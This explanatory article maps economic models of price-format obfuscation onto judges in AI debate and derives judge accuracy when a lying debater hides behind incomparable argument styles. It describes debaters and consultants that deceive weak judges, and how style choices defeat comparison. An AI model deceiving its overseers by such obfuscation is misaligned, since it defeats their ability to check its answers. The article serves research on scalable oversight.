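# Price-format and bounded-rationality contract models applied to judges in AI debate

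## What are these economic models, and what does a judge in an AI debate do?

In economics, bounded rationality describes how people decide when they lack the time, attention or skill to work out their best choice. Some of this research studies firms that understand their customers' limits and set and present prices with those limits in mind. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Two systems argue over a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which one won. Like the customer, the judge has to choose between rivals who understand what they are offering much better than she does.

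Suppose a bank customer is comparing two fee schedules. One bank charges a flat monthly amount plus a fee for each transfer. The other charges an annual percentage of the balance plus a fee for card payments abroad. Working out which is cheaper for her takes arithmetic that she may never do, and if she doesn't, she will probably stay with her current bank. *Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2011) quotes a European Commission report according to which only 9% of consumers had switched their current account in the previous two years, partly because offers were hard to compare.

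A judge in an AI debate might read two long arguments about whether a software update is safe to install. One gives numbered steps and cites lines of code. The other is continuous prose that relies on an analogy and expert opinion. The judge can't audit the software herself, so she has to decide from the two texts, and a step in one may have no counterpart in the other.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries only to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, because one agent's win is the other's loss.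 After training, the debate can be dropped, and the system simply gives its answer.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might pick Bali at first, Alaska after Alice's reply, and Bali again after Bob's, because each reply gives her a fact she lacked. She follows one line of argument and never sees the full list of considerations for and against each place. The hope is that if both agents are strong, they will end up on the line that matters.

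Irving and colleagues support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, this algorithm can check an answer that comes with easily verified evidence. If two debaters take turns replying to each other and both play optimally, the same algorithm can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that need little memory but may take an enormous amount of time. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until a single number is left,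 so the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that one number is prime.

The judge in that proof is a piece of code that carries out every step correctly, so it isn't swayed by writing style and never loses track of the argument. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, and rest the case for debate on the claim that, for real judges, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope for a stronger result, that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own.

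In the original game, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. In most experiments, however, the experimenter makes one debater defend the true answer and the other a false one, and rewards each only for winning. This arrangement is best called assigned-side debate. Irving and colleagues used it in their one machine experiment, where two agents saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar did not.

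The classifier's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the liar's successes clustered on 8 and 9. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because agents could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest agent could not show a gap in the stroke. Optimised play exposed the judge's weaknesses even in this toy setting, where the judge could not be flattered.

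Irving and colleagues also worried about human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions about the proposal: whether lying is still the harder task when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The second question is very close to the one economists ask about buyers and sellers.

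### Consultancy, the one-sided baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to find out what an opponent adds. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model may learn to sound right to raters who can't tell whether it is right.

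Michael and colleagues' judges answered questions about science fiction stories that they had not read. The experts, most of them university debaters, had the story and could reveal short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an available argument or quotation. More skilled experts should cause more errors of the first kind and fewer of the second. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, though, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats. They thought this might be because the model was still poor at both arguing and deceiving.

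Later results mostly favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. But a consultant who must lie half the time is an unusually bad adviser, and so an easy baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it has worked out itself. Its debates added a critic who was free to agree or disagree. With weaker AI models judging stronger ones on programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge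 tended to treat the critic's objection as another opinion rather than a claim to check.

Consultancy is the normal case outside the laboratory. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that anyone who asks a chatbot for an answer and then questions it about its reasons is in a consultancy. Debate would add a competitor to the chatbot. Economists have a long-standing result about the effect of adding a competitor, and newer results about when that effect fails to occur.

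### Price competition with a perfect buyer

The long-standing result comes from Bertrand competition, named after the French economist Joseph Bertrand. Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. A buyer wants one unit, will pay up to 1 for it, and takes the cheaper offer, choosing at random if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 0.60, each makes the sale half the time and expects to earn 0.30. If one firm drops its price to 0.59, it makes the sale for certain and earns 0.59. Its rival then has the same reason to charge 0.58, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium has both prices at zero, where a firm that raised its price would lose the buyer and still earn nothing. Two sellers are therefore enough to eliminate all profit, even if the buyer knows nothing about costs and can only tell which price is lower.

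The hope for debate is similar. A debater who exposes a falsehood wins the judge from its rival, as the firm at 0.59 wins the buyer, and if the judge recognises every exposure, a false position can't last. The analogy is imperfect because price competition is not zero-sum. Two firms that both charge 0.60 earn 0.60 between them, but they earn nothing at a price of zero, so both profit from a buyer who can't compare prices. Two debaters always have exactly one win between them, so a confused judge can't make both better off, but she can stop rewarding the one that told the truth. No published work appears to have applied these economic models to AI debate, so the parallel is an untested derivation.

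One more piece of game theory is needed, because firms facing an imperfect buyer often do best by being unpredictable. Piccione and Spiegler use an example with two currencies. Suppose a buyer can compare two prices only when both are in dollars or both in pounds. A cheap seller wants the comparison to happen and an expensive one wants to prevent it. If the expensive seller always quotes pounds, the cheap one will quote pounds too. So the expensive seller does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random according to a fixed probability distribution, that is, a list of the possible actions with a probability for each, adding up to one. Say it picks each currency half the time. If the cheap seller quotes dollars with probability q, the chance that the currencies match is

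½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. Had the expensive seller leaned towards pounds, say 70% of the time, the cheap one could have quoted pounds every time and forced a comparison with probability 0.7. If each seller picks each currency half the time, neither can improve on its result by changing its own odds, so this is a Nash equilibrium of their contest over the currency. That contest, unlike the wider market, is zero-sum: any rise in the chance of a comparison helps one seller exactly as much as it hurts the other.

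### Three ways a buyer falls short

In the newer models, the sellers are as rational as Bertrand's, but the buyer has limits beyond a lack of information. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, uses the term "bounded rationality" only for models that specify the procedure a person follows to reach a decision, and he wants that procedure to make sense and to resemble something people actually do. Three such procedures are relevant to a debate judge.

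In Piccione and Spiegler's model, two sellers compete for a buyer who has trouble comparing their offers. Each seller chooses a price and a format, which is a way of presenting the price without changing it. The two formats together determine the probability that the buyer can tell which offer is cheaper. When she can't, she stays with her default, the seller she happened to start with. Sellers can therefore usually earn a profit without making false statements or having a better product.

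Another buyer checks only part of what she is offered. A bank's fee schedule may list dozens of prices for different situations, and she looks at one or a few and judges the whole schedule by them. *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models firms that face this kind of buyer. When competition increases, the firms obfuscate more instead of offering better prices, so an extra competitor may not protect the person choosing.

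A buyer can also understand the whole offer but mispredict her own behavior. For example, she may take a credit card with six free months, sure that she will cancel before the charges begin, and then fail to cancel. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler have studied the contracts that firms write for such customers. They call a customer naive if she mispredicts her own later choices and sophisticated if she predicts them correctly. A judge in an AI debate also has later choices to predict, such as when to stop listening or which points to follow up.

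Rubinstein says he doesn't regard economic theory as a tool for predicting the future. He thinks it can at most clarify concepts and offer explanations that don't rule out others. Results about bank fees can therefore suggest hypotheses about judges, but those hypotheses have to be tested in experiments with judges.

### Why the question is open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Its research agenda, published in August 2025, includes a page on economics, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which lists problems on bounded rationality. According to the page, much alignment work models bounded rationality as a limit on computation. The first problem is whether "other formalisations of bounded rationality in the debate game suggest different equilibria" from those with computationally bounded or unbounded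 agents. The fund has grown to £27 million, and its first 60 grants went to fields that include economics, according to UK AISI. It is now closed to applications, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The agenda's own example of the computational approach is *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The original game could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. Their result concerns limits on how long the participants can compute. A buyer who gives up when one price is monthly and the other annual has a different kind of limit,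 because she has plenty of time to do the sum but doesn't do it.

The wording doesn't specify whose rationality is bounded. Most of the surrounding text is about predicting how powerful AI systems will behave, which suggests it means the debaters. But UK AISI also recommends studying cases where both sides are bounded, the human side much more so. Piccione, Spiegler and Eliaz model the extreme version of that case, in which sellers are fully strategic and the buyer follows a simple rule.

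The gap matters for UK AISI's own plans. The institute has sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, for an AI research assistant trained by debate. The training is supposed to make honesty the equilibrium strategy. That requires a way to rule out obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. It also requires what UK AISI calls good human input, meaning that the human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people actually judge. A judge who compares only like with like, or who checks one step and trusts the rest, could fail to meet that condition even if every flaw were easy to find.

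## How do sellers profit when buyers cannot compare price formats?

If a buyer can compare only prices in similar formats, sellers have a reason to use different ones. Piccione and Spiegler found that how much sellers gain from this depends partly on how often the buyer fails to compare prices and partly on whether some formats are harder to compare than others.

### The market

Two firms with no costs compete in a Bertrand market for one buyer, who will pay up to 1. Each firm chooses a price p and, unlike in the standard Bertrand model, a format x from a finite set X, without seeing the other's choices.

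A single function, π, describes the buyer's limited ability to compare prices. If her current firm uses format x and the other firm uses format y, she can compare the two prices with probability π(x, y). She can always compare two prices in the same format, so π(x, x) = 1. The set of formats X and the function π together form the comparability structure. A value of 0.3 can mean that one buyer manages the comparison 30% of the time, or that 30% of buyers know how to do it. Most of the results assume that π(x, y) = π(y, x), which seems reasonable for units of measurement, since converting pounds to kilograms is about as hard as converting kilograms to pounds.

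Her default is equally likely to be either firm, and she leaves it only if she makes the comparison and the other firm is strictly cheaper. She may fail to rank two offers, but she never ranks them wrongly, unlike the buyer who checks one part of an offer and may misjudge the whole.

The firms' expected profits follow from this procedure:

| | Firm 1 is cheaper | Firm 1 is dearer | Prices are equal |
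|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 earns | p₁ · (1 + π)/2 | p₁ · (1 − π)/2 | p₁/2 |
| Firm 2 earns | p₂ · (1 − π)/2 | p₂ · (1 + π)/2 | p₂/2 |

Suppose firm 1 charges 0.50 and firm 2 charges 0.80. The buyer can compare the prices with probability π = 0.4, and otherwise she picks a firm at random. Firm 1 makes the sale 70% of the time and earns 0.35 on average, while firm 2 makes it 30% of the time and earns 0.24. If the buyer could never compare, the more expensive firm would do better, earning 0.40 on average to firm 1's 0.25. If she could always compare, firm 2 would earn nothing.

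### Hiding and seeking

Piccione and Spiegler isolate the conflict between a cheap firm and an expensive one in an auxiliary hide-and-seek game without prices. A seeker takes the cheap firm's position and a hider takes the expensive firm's, and each picks a format. The seeker receives the comparison probability π, and the hider loses the same amount. With the two currencies of the previous section, the seeker can guarantee a match half the time, and the hider can prevent the seeker from doing better. Every finite zero-sum game has such a value. Here it is v*, the comparison probability when both players choose their formats optimally.

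In this game, each firm draws its price at random from a range, and whether it wants buyers to compare prices depends on the draw. A firm at the bottom of the range can only gain customers from a comparison, because its rival almost certainly charges more, while a firm at the top can only lose them. A firm in between wants buyers to compare it with more expensive rivals but not with cheaper ones.

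The value v* also determines the least that a firm can be sure of earning. Imagine a rival that cares only about hurting the firm. It would charge zero and choose its formats as a seeker. The firm then loses every comparison and keeps only the buyers who start with it and can't compare. Since it can't win anyone over, it should charge those buyers the full 1 and hide as well as it can, which earns

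½ · (1 − v*).

This is the max-min payoff. Piccione and Spiegler call a market "constrained competitive" when firms earn exactly this much. Competition has then removed all the profit except what the buyer's limited ability to compare price formats makes unavoidable.

Proposition 1 of the paper identifies the markets where that remainder is zero. In a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms use the same strategy, both charge zero with certainty exactly when some format x* is comparable with every format, so that π(y, x*) = 1 for all y. Suppose instead that prices were positive, and take the lowest price at which firms use some format that isn't universally comparable. A firm charging that price could switch to x*. This would change nothing against cheaper rivals, whose formats are already comparable with every other, and would win more customers from more expensive ones. Firms would therefore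 switch until they used only universally comparable formats, and undercutting would then drive the price to zero.

Without a universal format, no equilibrium in fixed prices exists, so the firms have to randomise their prices. If both firms charged the same positive price, either could copy the other's format, cut its price slightly and take the whole market. If one were cheaper, it could raise its price part of the way to its rival's without losing customers. If both charged zero, neither would make a profit, but either could switch to a strategy that guarantees it a positive one (its max-min payoff).

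### Formats with nothing in common

Suppose there are m formats, and the buyer can compare two offers only if both firms happen to use the same one. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm picks a format uniformly at random, whatever its price, so the formats match with probability 1/m. Write F(p) for the probability that the rival charges p or less. A firm that charges p earns

p · ½ · [1 + (1/m)(1 − F(p)) − (1/m)F(p)].

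Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the buyers who start with the firm, the next term represents those it wins from a more expensive rival, and the last term represents those it loses to a cheaper one.

A firm randomizes only among prices that earn it the same profit. The highest price in use is 1, because a firm that loses every comparison has no reason to charge less. At that price F(1) = 1, so the profit is ½(1 − 1/m), or (m − 1)/(2m). At the lowest price in use, p, the firm wins every comparison and earns p · ½ · (1 + 1/m). Setting the two profits equal gives a lowest price of (m − 1)/(m + 1).

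| Number of formats | Chance of a comparison | Lowest price | Each firm's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

With two formats, a firm that charges 1 makes a quarter of the sales, one that charges 0.50 makes half, and one that charges 1/3 makes three quarters, so each earns 0.25. Two firms that secretly agreed to charge 1 would earn 0.50 each. With ten mutually incomparable formats, each firm earns nine tenths as much without any agreement.

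Still, these profits are only the max-min payoffs, since v* is 1/m here. Competition has done all it can.

### When competition does all it can

What makes this case special is that a firm can choose its formats so that its rival's format stops mattering. If one firm mixes evenly over the m formats, the buyer compares with probability 1/m whatever the other does. Piccione and Spiegler call this property weighted regularity. Formally, a comparability structure is weighted-regular if there are weights β(y) on the formats, adding up to 1, such that

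Σ β(y) · π(x, y)

has the same value for every format x, where the sum runs over all y. A mixture with these weights is a best choice for both the hider and the seeker, so the common value must be v*.

Theorem 1 says that in any symmetric equilibrium, firms earn the max-min payoff if and only if the structure is weighted-regular.

The argument for one direction starts from a safe option. Under weighted regularity a firm can always use the neutral mixture, whatever price it has drawn. At price p this gives it a market share of at least

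½ · [1 + (1 − F(p))v* − F(p)v*].

A firm's market share is above a half at low prices and below a half at high ones. It averages exactly a half over the prices the firm charges, because the two firms are identical and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. At a price of 1, the firm's share and profit are both ½(1 − v*). Every other price it charges must yield the same profit.

If the structure isn't weighted-regular, the formats that are good for seeking differ from those that are good for hiding, and each firm uses some of both, depending on its price. Its overall mixture averages the two, so it can't be the best mixture for a seeker. Each firm's attempts to hide when it is expensive therefore make it easier for its rival to hide. A rival that charges 1 can find a format that keeps the probability of comparison below v*, so it earns more than the max-min payoff.

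Weighted regularity also determines the prices. Corollary 1 gives the probability that a firm charges p or less as

F*(p) = 1 − [(1 − v*)/(2v*)] · [(1 − p)/p],

for prices from (1 − v*)/(1 + v*) up to 1. The case of m formats is this formula with v* = 1/m. The same formula comes out of Hal Varian's 1980 model of sales when there are two firms. In that model a fixed fraction of customers compare all prices and the rest never do. So in a weighted-regular market, firms set prices as if a fixed fraction v* of buyers compared everything.

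According to Theorem 2, the chance of a comparison in equilibrium is the same whatever prices the two firms charge if and only if the structure is weighted-regular, and it then equals v*. So when weighted regularity fails, price and format must be correlated. They can also be correlated when it holds. For example, if two formats are exact duplicates, firms could use one at low prices and the other at high prices without changing anyone's profit.

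When comparability doesn't depend on which offer the buyer saw first, weighted regularity is both necessary and sufficient for max-min profits. When it does depend on the order, weighted regularity still guarantees max-min profits, but some structures without it also produce them. *Competitive Framing* (Spiegler, 2014) extends weighted regularity to a wider class of models in which marketing messages influence the buyer's frame.

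### Similar formats and complex formats

Whether a real market is weighted-regular depends on why buyers find comparisons hard. Piccione and Spiegler show this with structures that have only two categories of format, W and Z. The buyer can compare two different formats with probability q_W if both are in W, q_Z if both are in Z, and q if they come from different categories. With n_W formats in W, the average comparability within W is

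q*_W = [1 + q_W(n_W − 1)]/n_W,

and q*_Z is defined in the same way. It is the chance that she can compare two offers whose formats were drawn independently from the category. The 1 is there because the two draws are sometimes the same format. Let Z be the category with the higher average. The structure is weighted-regular exactly when

(q*_W − q)(q*_Z − q) ≥ 0,

which means that q doesn't lie strictly between the two averages.

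One way to satisfy the condition is for q, the chance that a buyer can compare prices across formats, to be lower than the chance within either format. This fits categories that differ in kind, such as metric and imperial units, where people convert more easily within a system than across systems. Neither system is better for hiding a price, because the difficulty of comparison depends on whether the rival uses the same one. Except in a borderline case where all three chances are equal, firms choose their formats independently of their prices, so a buyer cannot infer from an offer in ounces whether it is expensive. Firms earn max-min profits.

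The condition fails when q lies between the averages. The formats in Z are then easier to compare than those in W, whatever the other firm does. Firms use the simple formats in Z when they price below a cutoff and the complex formats in W when they price above it, and their profits exceed the max-min level.

Piccione and Spiegler's star graph shows both cases in one market. Firms can quote prices in one major currency or in any of four minor ones. With probability q, the buyer knows the exchange rate between the major currency and any given minor one, but the buyer never knows the rate between two minor ones. The four minor currencies make up W, with an average comparability of ¼, and the major currency alone makes up Z, with an average of 1. The structure is weighted-regular as long as q is at most ¼. If q is 0.1, firms quote the major currency one time in seven and each minor currency three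 times in fourteen, regardless of the price they set. The buyer can then compare the firms' prices with a probability of about 0.23, and each firm earns about 0.39.

If q is ½, a price quoted in the major currency is more likely to be compared, even when the rival uses a minor one. Firms use the major currency when they charge less than ⅔ and a minor currency when they charge more. The max-min payoff is now ¼, but each firm earns ⅓.

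Laboratory markets give some support to the link between high prices and complexity. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) describes an experiment for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in which two sellers offered identical objects and could split a price into as many as 16 parts that buyers had to add up. Average asking prices were over 60% higher than in markets where each price was a single number. Models fitted to the data implied that a seller facing a low-priced rival could often profit most by setting a high price with high complexity instead of undercutting. However, this is an estimate of the seller's best reply and doesn't show that sellers consistently paired high prices with high complexity. Beckett reports that an earlier experiment by Kalaycı found only limited evidence that sellers with higher prices chose more complexity. Buyers in these markets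 also had difficulty adding up each price, whereas Piccione and Spiegler's buyer has trouble only with comparing prices.

### A reform that raises prices

When price formats differ in complexity, making two of them easier to compare can leave the buyer worse off, because firms change their offers in response. If the offers stayed the same, easier comparison could only help her, since she would find the cheaper one more often.

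The effect comes from the formula for profits in that case. Let a be the probability that a firm charges less than the cutoff, and so uses a simple format:

a = (q − q*_W)/(q*_Z − q*_W).

Each firm then earns

½ · [a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − q*_W)].

This is the profit of a firm that charges 1 and uses a complex format. With probability a, its rival uses a simple format, and the buyer can compare the two formats with probability q. Otherwise the rival also uses a complex format, and the buyer can compare them with probability only q*_W. The comparability of two simple formats, q*_Z, affects this firm's profit only by changing a.

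In this example, q is 0.5. The market has four complex formats that cannot be compared with each other, so q*_W is 0.25. It also has two simple formats, which the buyer can compare with each other 60% of the time, so q*_Z is 0.8. A regulator merges the two simple formats into one standard format, which raises q*_Z to 1. The middle column of figures below shows the result. The last column shows a different reform, in which the regulator leaves the simple formats alone and makes the complex ones comparable with each other 20% of the time.

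| | No reform | Simple formats merged | Complex formats partly comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average comparability, simple formats | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average comparability, complex formats | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chance that a firm uses a simple format | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Chance of a comparison for a firm charging 1 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.425 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.318 | 0.333 | 0.288 |
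| Chance that the buyer switches firms | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.231 |

Merging the simple formats raises each firm's profit from about 0.318 to 0.333 and the average price the buyer pays by almost 5%. A firm whose price is at the cutoff is more expensive than any rival using a simple format. If it also used a simple format, it would now always lose to such a rival, whereas before the merger the buyer sometimes failed to compare them. The firm therefore switches to a complex format. As more firms do this, an expensive firm more often faces a rival that also uses a complex format, so the buyer compares its offer less often than before the merger.

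*Framing Competition* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, gives a starker example with two basic formats and four complex ones. The buyer can compare each complex format with just one of the basic ones. When the buyer cannot compare the two basic formats with each other, firms use only those and earn ¼ each, the max-min payoff. When the basic formats become fully comparable, firms with high prices switch to the complex ones and profits rise to ⅓, so the buyer pays more despite being able to compare more formats.

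Other reforms do lower profits, such as making complex formats easier to compare with each other, as in the last column, or with simple ones. In the star graph, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts each firm's profit from 0.333 to 0.208. At q = 1 the major currency is universally comparable, and the price falls to zero by Proposition 1. The risk lies in making simple formats even easier to compare. Spiegler (2016) also concludes, in the literature review *Choice Complexity and Market Competition*, that firms' reactions can weaken the benefits of regulation.

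The table shows that switching can mislead regulators who treat it as a sign of healthy competition. When the buyer can compare the two prices, her default is the more expensive firm half the time, so the switching rate is half the comparison rate. In weighted-regular markets, more switching goes with lower profits. But both reforms in the table reduce switching, and only one reduces profits.

### What the model takes for granted

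Piccione and Spiegler treat the buyer's ability to compare formats as given, as economists usually treat tastes. A buyer might instead decide beforehand whether to learn the conversion rates, but they reply that she would make that decision with many markets in mind, so her ability in any one market would still be roughly fixed. They leave open what would happen if it were not. They also accept that buyers might eventually abandon firms with opaque formats, which would give firms a reason to be clearer. In the model, however, the buyer's first firm is chosen at random.

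Another assumption is that no firm can charge more than 1, the product's value to the buyer, even if she doesn't understand the price. Piccione and Spiegler justify this by saying that she notices when she has paid more than that and can then back out. This is plausible for a bank account with a monthly statement, but less so for a purchase whose true cost never becomes clear, where the model may understate the harm. The model also lets a firm combine any format with any price, which excludes cases where the way a price is broken down determines the total.

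Profits depend most on when firms choose their formats. In the model, firms choose price and format together, which Piccione and Spiegler think is realistic for many markets, especially online. But a firm may be stuck with its format long after it has changed its price. If firms commit to formats first, see each other's choice and only then set prices, each earns ½[1 − π(x₁, x₂)], so both want formats that the buyer can't compare. The max-min outcome remains possible in a weighted-regular market, but outcomes worse for the buyer also become possible. With two incomparable currencies, one firm can choose dollars and the other pounds, and each then charges 1 and earns ½. Even a universal format no longer guarantees a price of zero. In the star graph with q = 1, both firms can, in equilibrium, avoid the major currency and mix over the four minor ones, earning 0.375 each.

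Mamadehussene and Silva (2020), in *The Equivalence Between Sequential and Simultaneous Firm Decisions*, cite Piccione and Spiegler's model as one where the timing of firms' decisions can matter, but give a general reason why it matters less in markets with many firms. If each buyer considers only a few of the firms, and firms don't know which ones, then a firm's early choice barely affects its rivals' prices, because any given rival is probably not competing with it for a particular buyer. Committing to that choice first therefore leads to nearly the same equilibrium as choosing everything at once. The argument doesn't apply when there are only two firms, because each knows who its rival is.

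Sellers who meet repeatedly can also keep prices up by cooperating. In *Choosing not to compete*, Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017) ran laboratory markets in which three participants acted as firms selling to simulated buyers. Two of the three could either keep their own format or adopt the third firm's. The firms kept their formats different and their prices high, as theory predicts, but they did not do so by playing best replies to each other. Prices were highest when firms could observe their rivals and many buyers were ready to compare offers in the same format. Profits were lowest when there were just as many such buyers but firms had no information about their rivals. Crosetto and Gaudeul conclude that the firms cooperated by leaving each other's formats alone, because copying one would have started a price war.

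## What does the price-format model imply for a debate judge?

Unlike two sellers, two debaters who gain only by winning can't both benefit from confusion. Some of Piccione and Spiegler's findings about markets therefore change in a debate, and how much changes depends on what the debaters want.

### From offers to arguments

In a debate, the counterpart of a price format is anything a debater could change about an argument without changing the answer it defends, such as its vocabulary, length, tone, or the way it breaks a question into smaller ones. The counterpart of the price is slant, which is how far an answer departs from the truth in its debater's favour.

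| In the market | In the debate |
|---|---|
| Price | Slant |
| Price format | Style, vocabulary, length or decomposition of the argument |
| Chance that the buyer can tell which price is lower | Chance that the judge can tell which answer is closer to the truth |
| The firm the buyer starts with | The answer the judge picks when she can't tell |

Piccione and Spiegler don't discuss debate. The translation and all the figures for judges that follow from it are new, untested derivations.

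Experimenters can at least distinguish format from substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which a content plan fixes the facts, evidence and conclusion of each speech, while a style plan controls only how the speech connects them. The style plan can't change the order of the sentences or how certain they sound, so it covers less than "format" does here.

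In real debates, an argument's style is harder to separate from its content. An argument may be longer because it contains more evidence. A liar may also be unable to use every style, since it can't cite a line of code that doesn't exist. In the market model, any price can appear in any format, so in the translated model, any falsehood can appear in any style. If some styles only work for true answers, the liar has fewer to choose from, and the judge should do better than the model implies.

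The closest published work uses other models of the judge. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) asks which rule for naming the winner works best when the truth determines what arguments each debater has. In its example, two economists disagree about whether minimum wage increases are associated with higher or lower productivity, and a politician learns something from how many historical examples each could have cited. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who talks to several AI systems with different goals. She can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to her own.

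*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It compares zero-sum debate to cheap talk, a type of game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender and receiver want different things. Such a game can have an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, so even the best judge is no more accurate than she was before the debate. The judge in the price-format model does better because a successful comparison shows her which answer is closer to the truth. Whether debate helps at all thus depends on whether judges can sometimes check one argument against another.

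### When debaters gain only by winning

In assigned-side debate, neither debater can switch sides. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, forbid debaters to concede and tell them that "winning the game is the primary objective."

Suppose the judge picks the true answer whenever she can compare the two arguments, and otherwise tosses a coin. If she can compare them with probability π, she is right with probability

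π + ½(1 − π) = ½(1 + π).

The honest debater wants π to be as high as possible and the liar wants it to be as low as possible. This is the hide-and-seek game, with the honest debater as seeker and the liar as hider. If both choose their formats optimally, π equals v* and the judge's accuracy is

½(1 + v*).

In the market model, the same expression is the market share a firm is guaranteed when it has the lowest price. In a sense, the honest debater is a firm that always charges the lowest price, and the liar is one that always charges the highest.

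| Formats available | v* | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, none comparable with another | 0.50 | 75% |
| 4, none comparable with another | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 10, none comparable with another | 0.10 | 55% |
| Star graph, q = 0.1 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Star graph, q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 75% |

In the star graph, plain language can stand for the major currency and four technical vocabularies for the minor ones, so q is the chance that the judge can compare a plain argument with a technical one. When q is 0.1, both debaters mix the five styles in the same proportions, so the judge can't tell from style who is honest. When q is 0.5, the honest debater always uses plain language and the liar never does. A judge who noticed this could pick the plain argument, but the judge in this model infers nothing from style.

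Inverting the formula gives a comparison probability from an observed accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right after 84% of debates, which matches the accuracy of a judge who can compare the arguments 68% of the time and otherwise guesses. The 68% may differ from v*, because v* assumes that both debaters play optimally. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily, in which case accuracy would fall as dishonest debaters improved. If honest debaters missed good arguments, that would bias the 68% downward instead.

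The formula also assumes that the debaters choose their formats without seeing each other's, but when they take turns, the second speaker can react to the first. If no two formats are comparable and nobody changes format after the first speech, an honest debater who speaks second can copy the liar's format and win every time, while a liar who speaks second can choose a different format and leave the judge guessing, with 50% accuracy. If the speaking order is random, accuracy averages 75% however many formats there are, compared with 55% in the table for ten formats.

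*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that sequential debates favour the second debater. This fits the model but isn't good evidence for it, since having the last word could help for many other reasons.

### When the judge already leans one way

Real judges rarely toss a coin. Let d be the probability that the judge picks the true answer when she can't compare the arguments. Her accuracy is then

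v* + (1 − v*)d.

The best formats for each debater don't change, because a comparison still helps the honest debater and hurts the liar as long as d is below 1. But the judge's accuracy changes a lot. With two incomparable formats, a judge who leans towards the truth (d = 0.8) is right 90% of the time, and one who leans against it (d = 0.2) is right 60% of the time. With ten formats, the first judge is right 82% of the time and the second only 28%, even though the honest debater plays perfectly.

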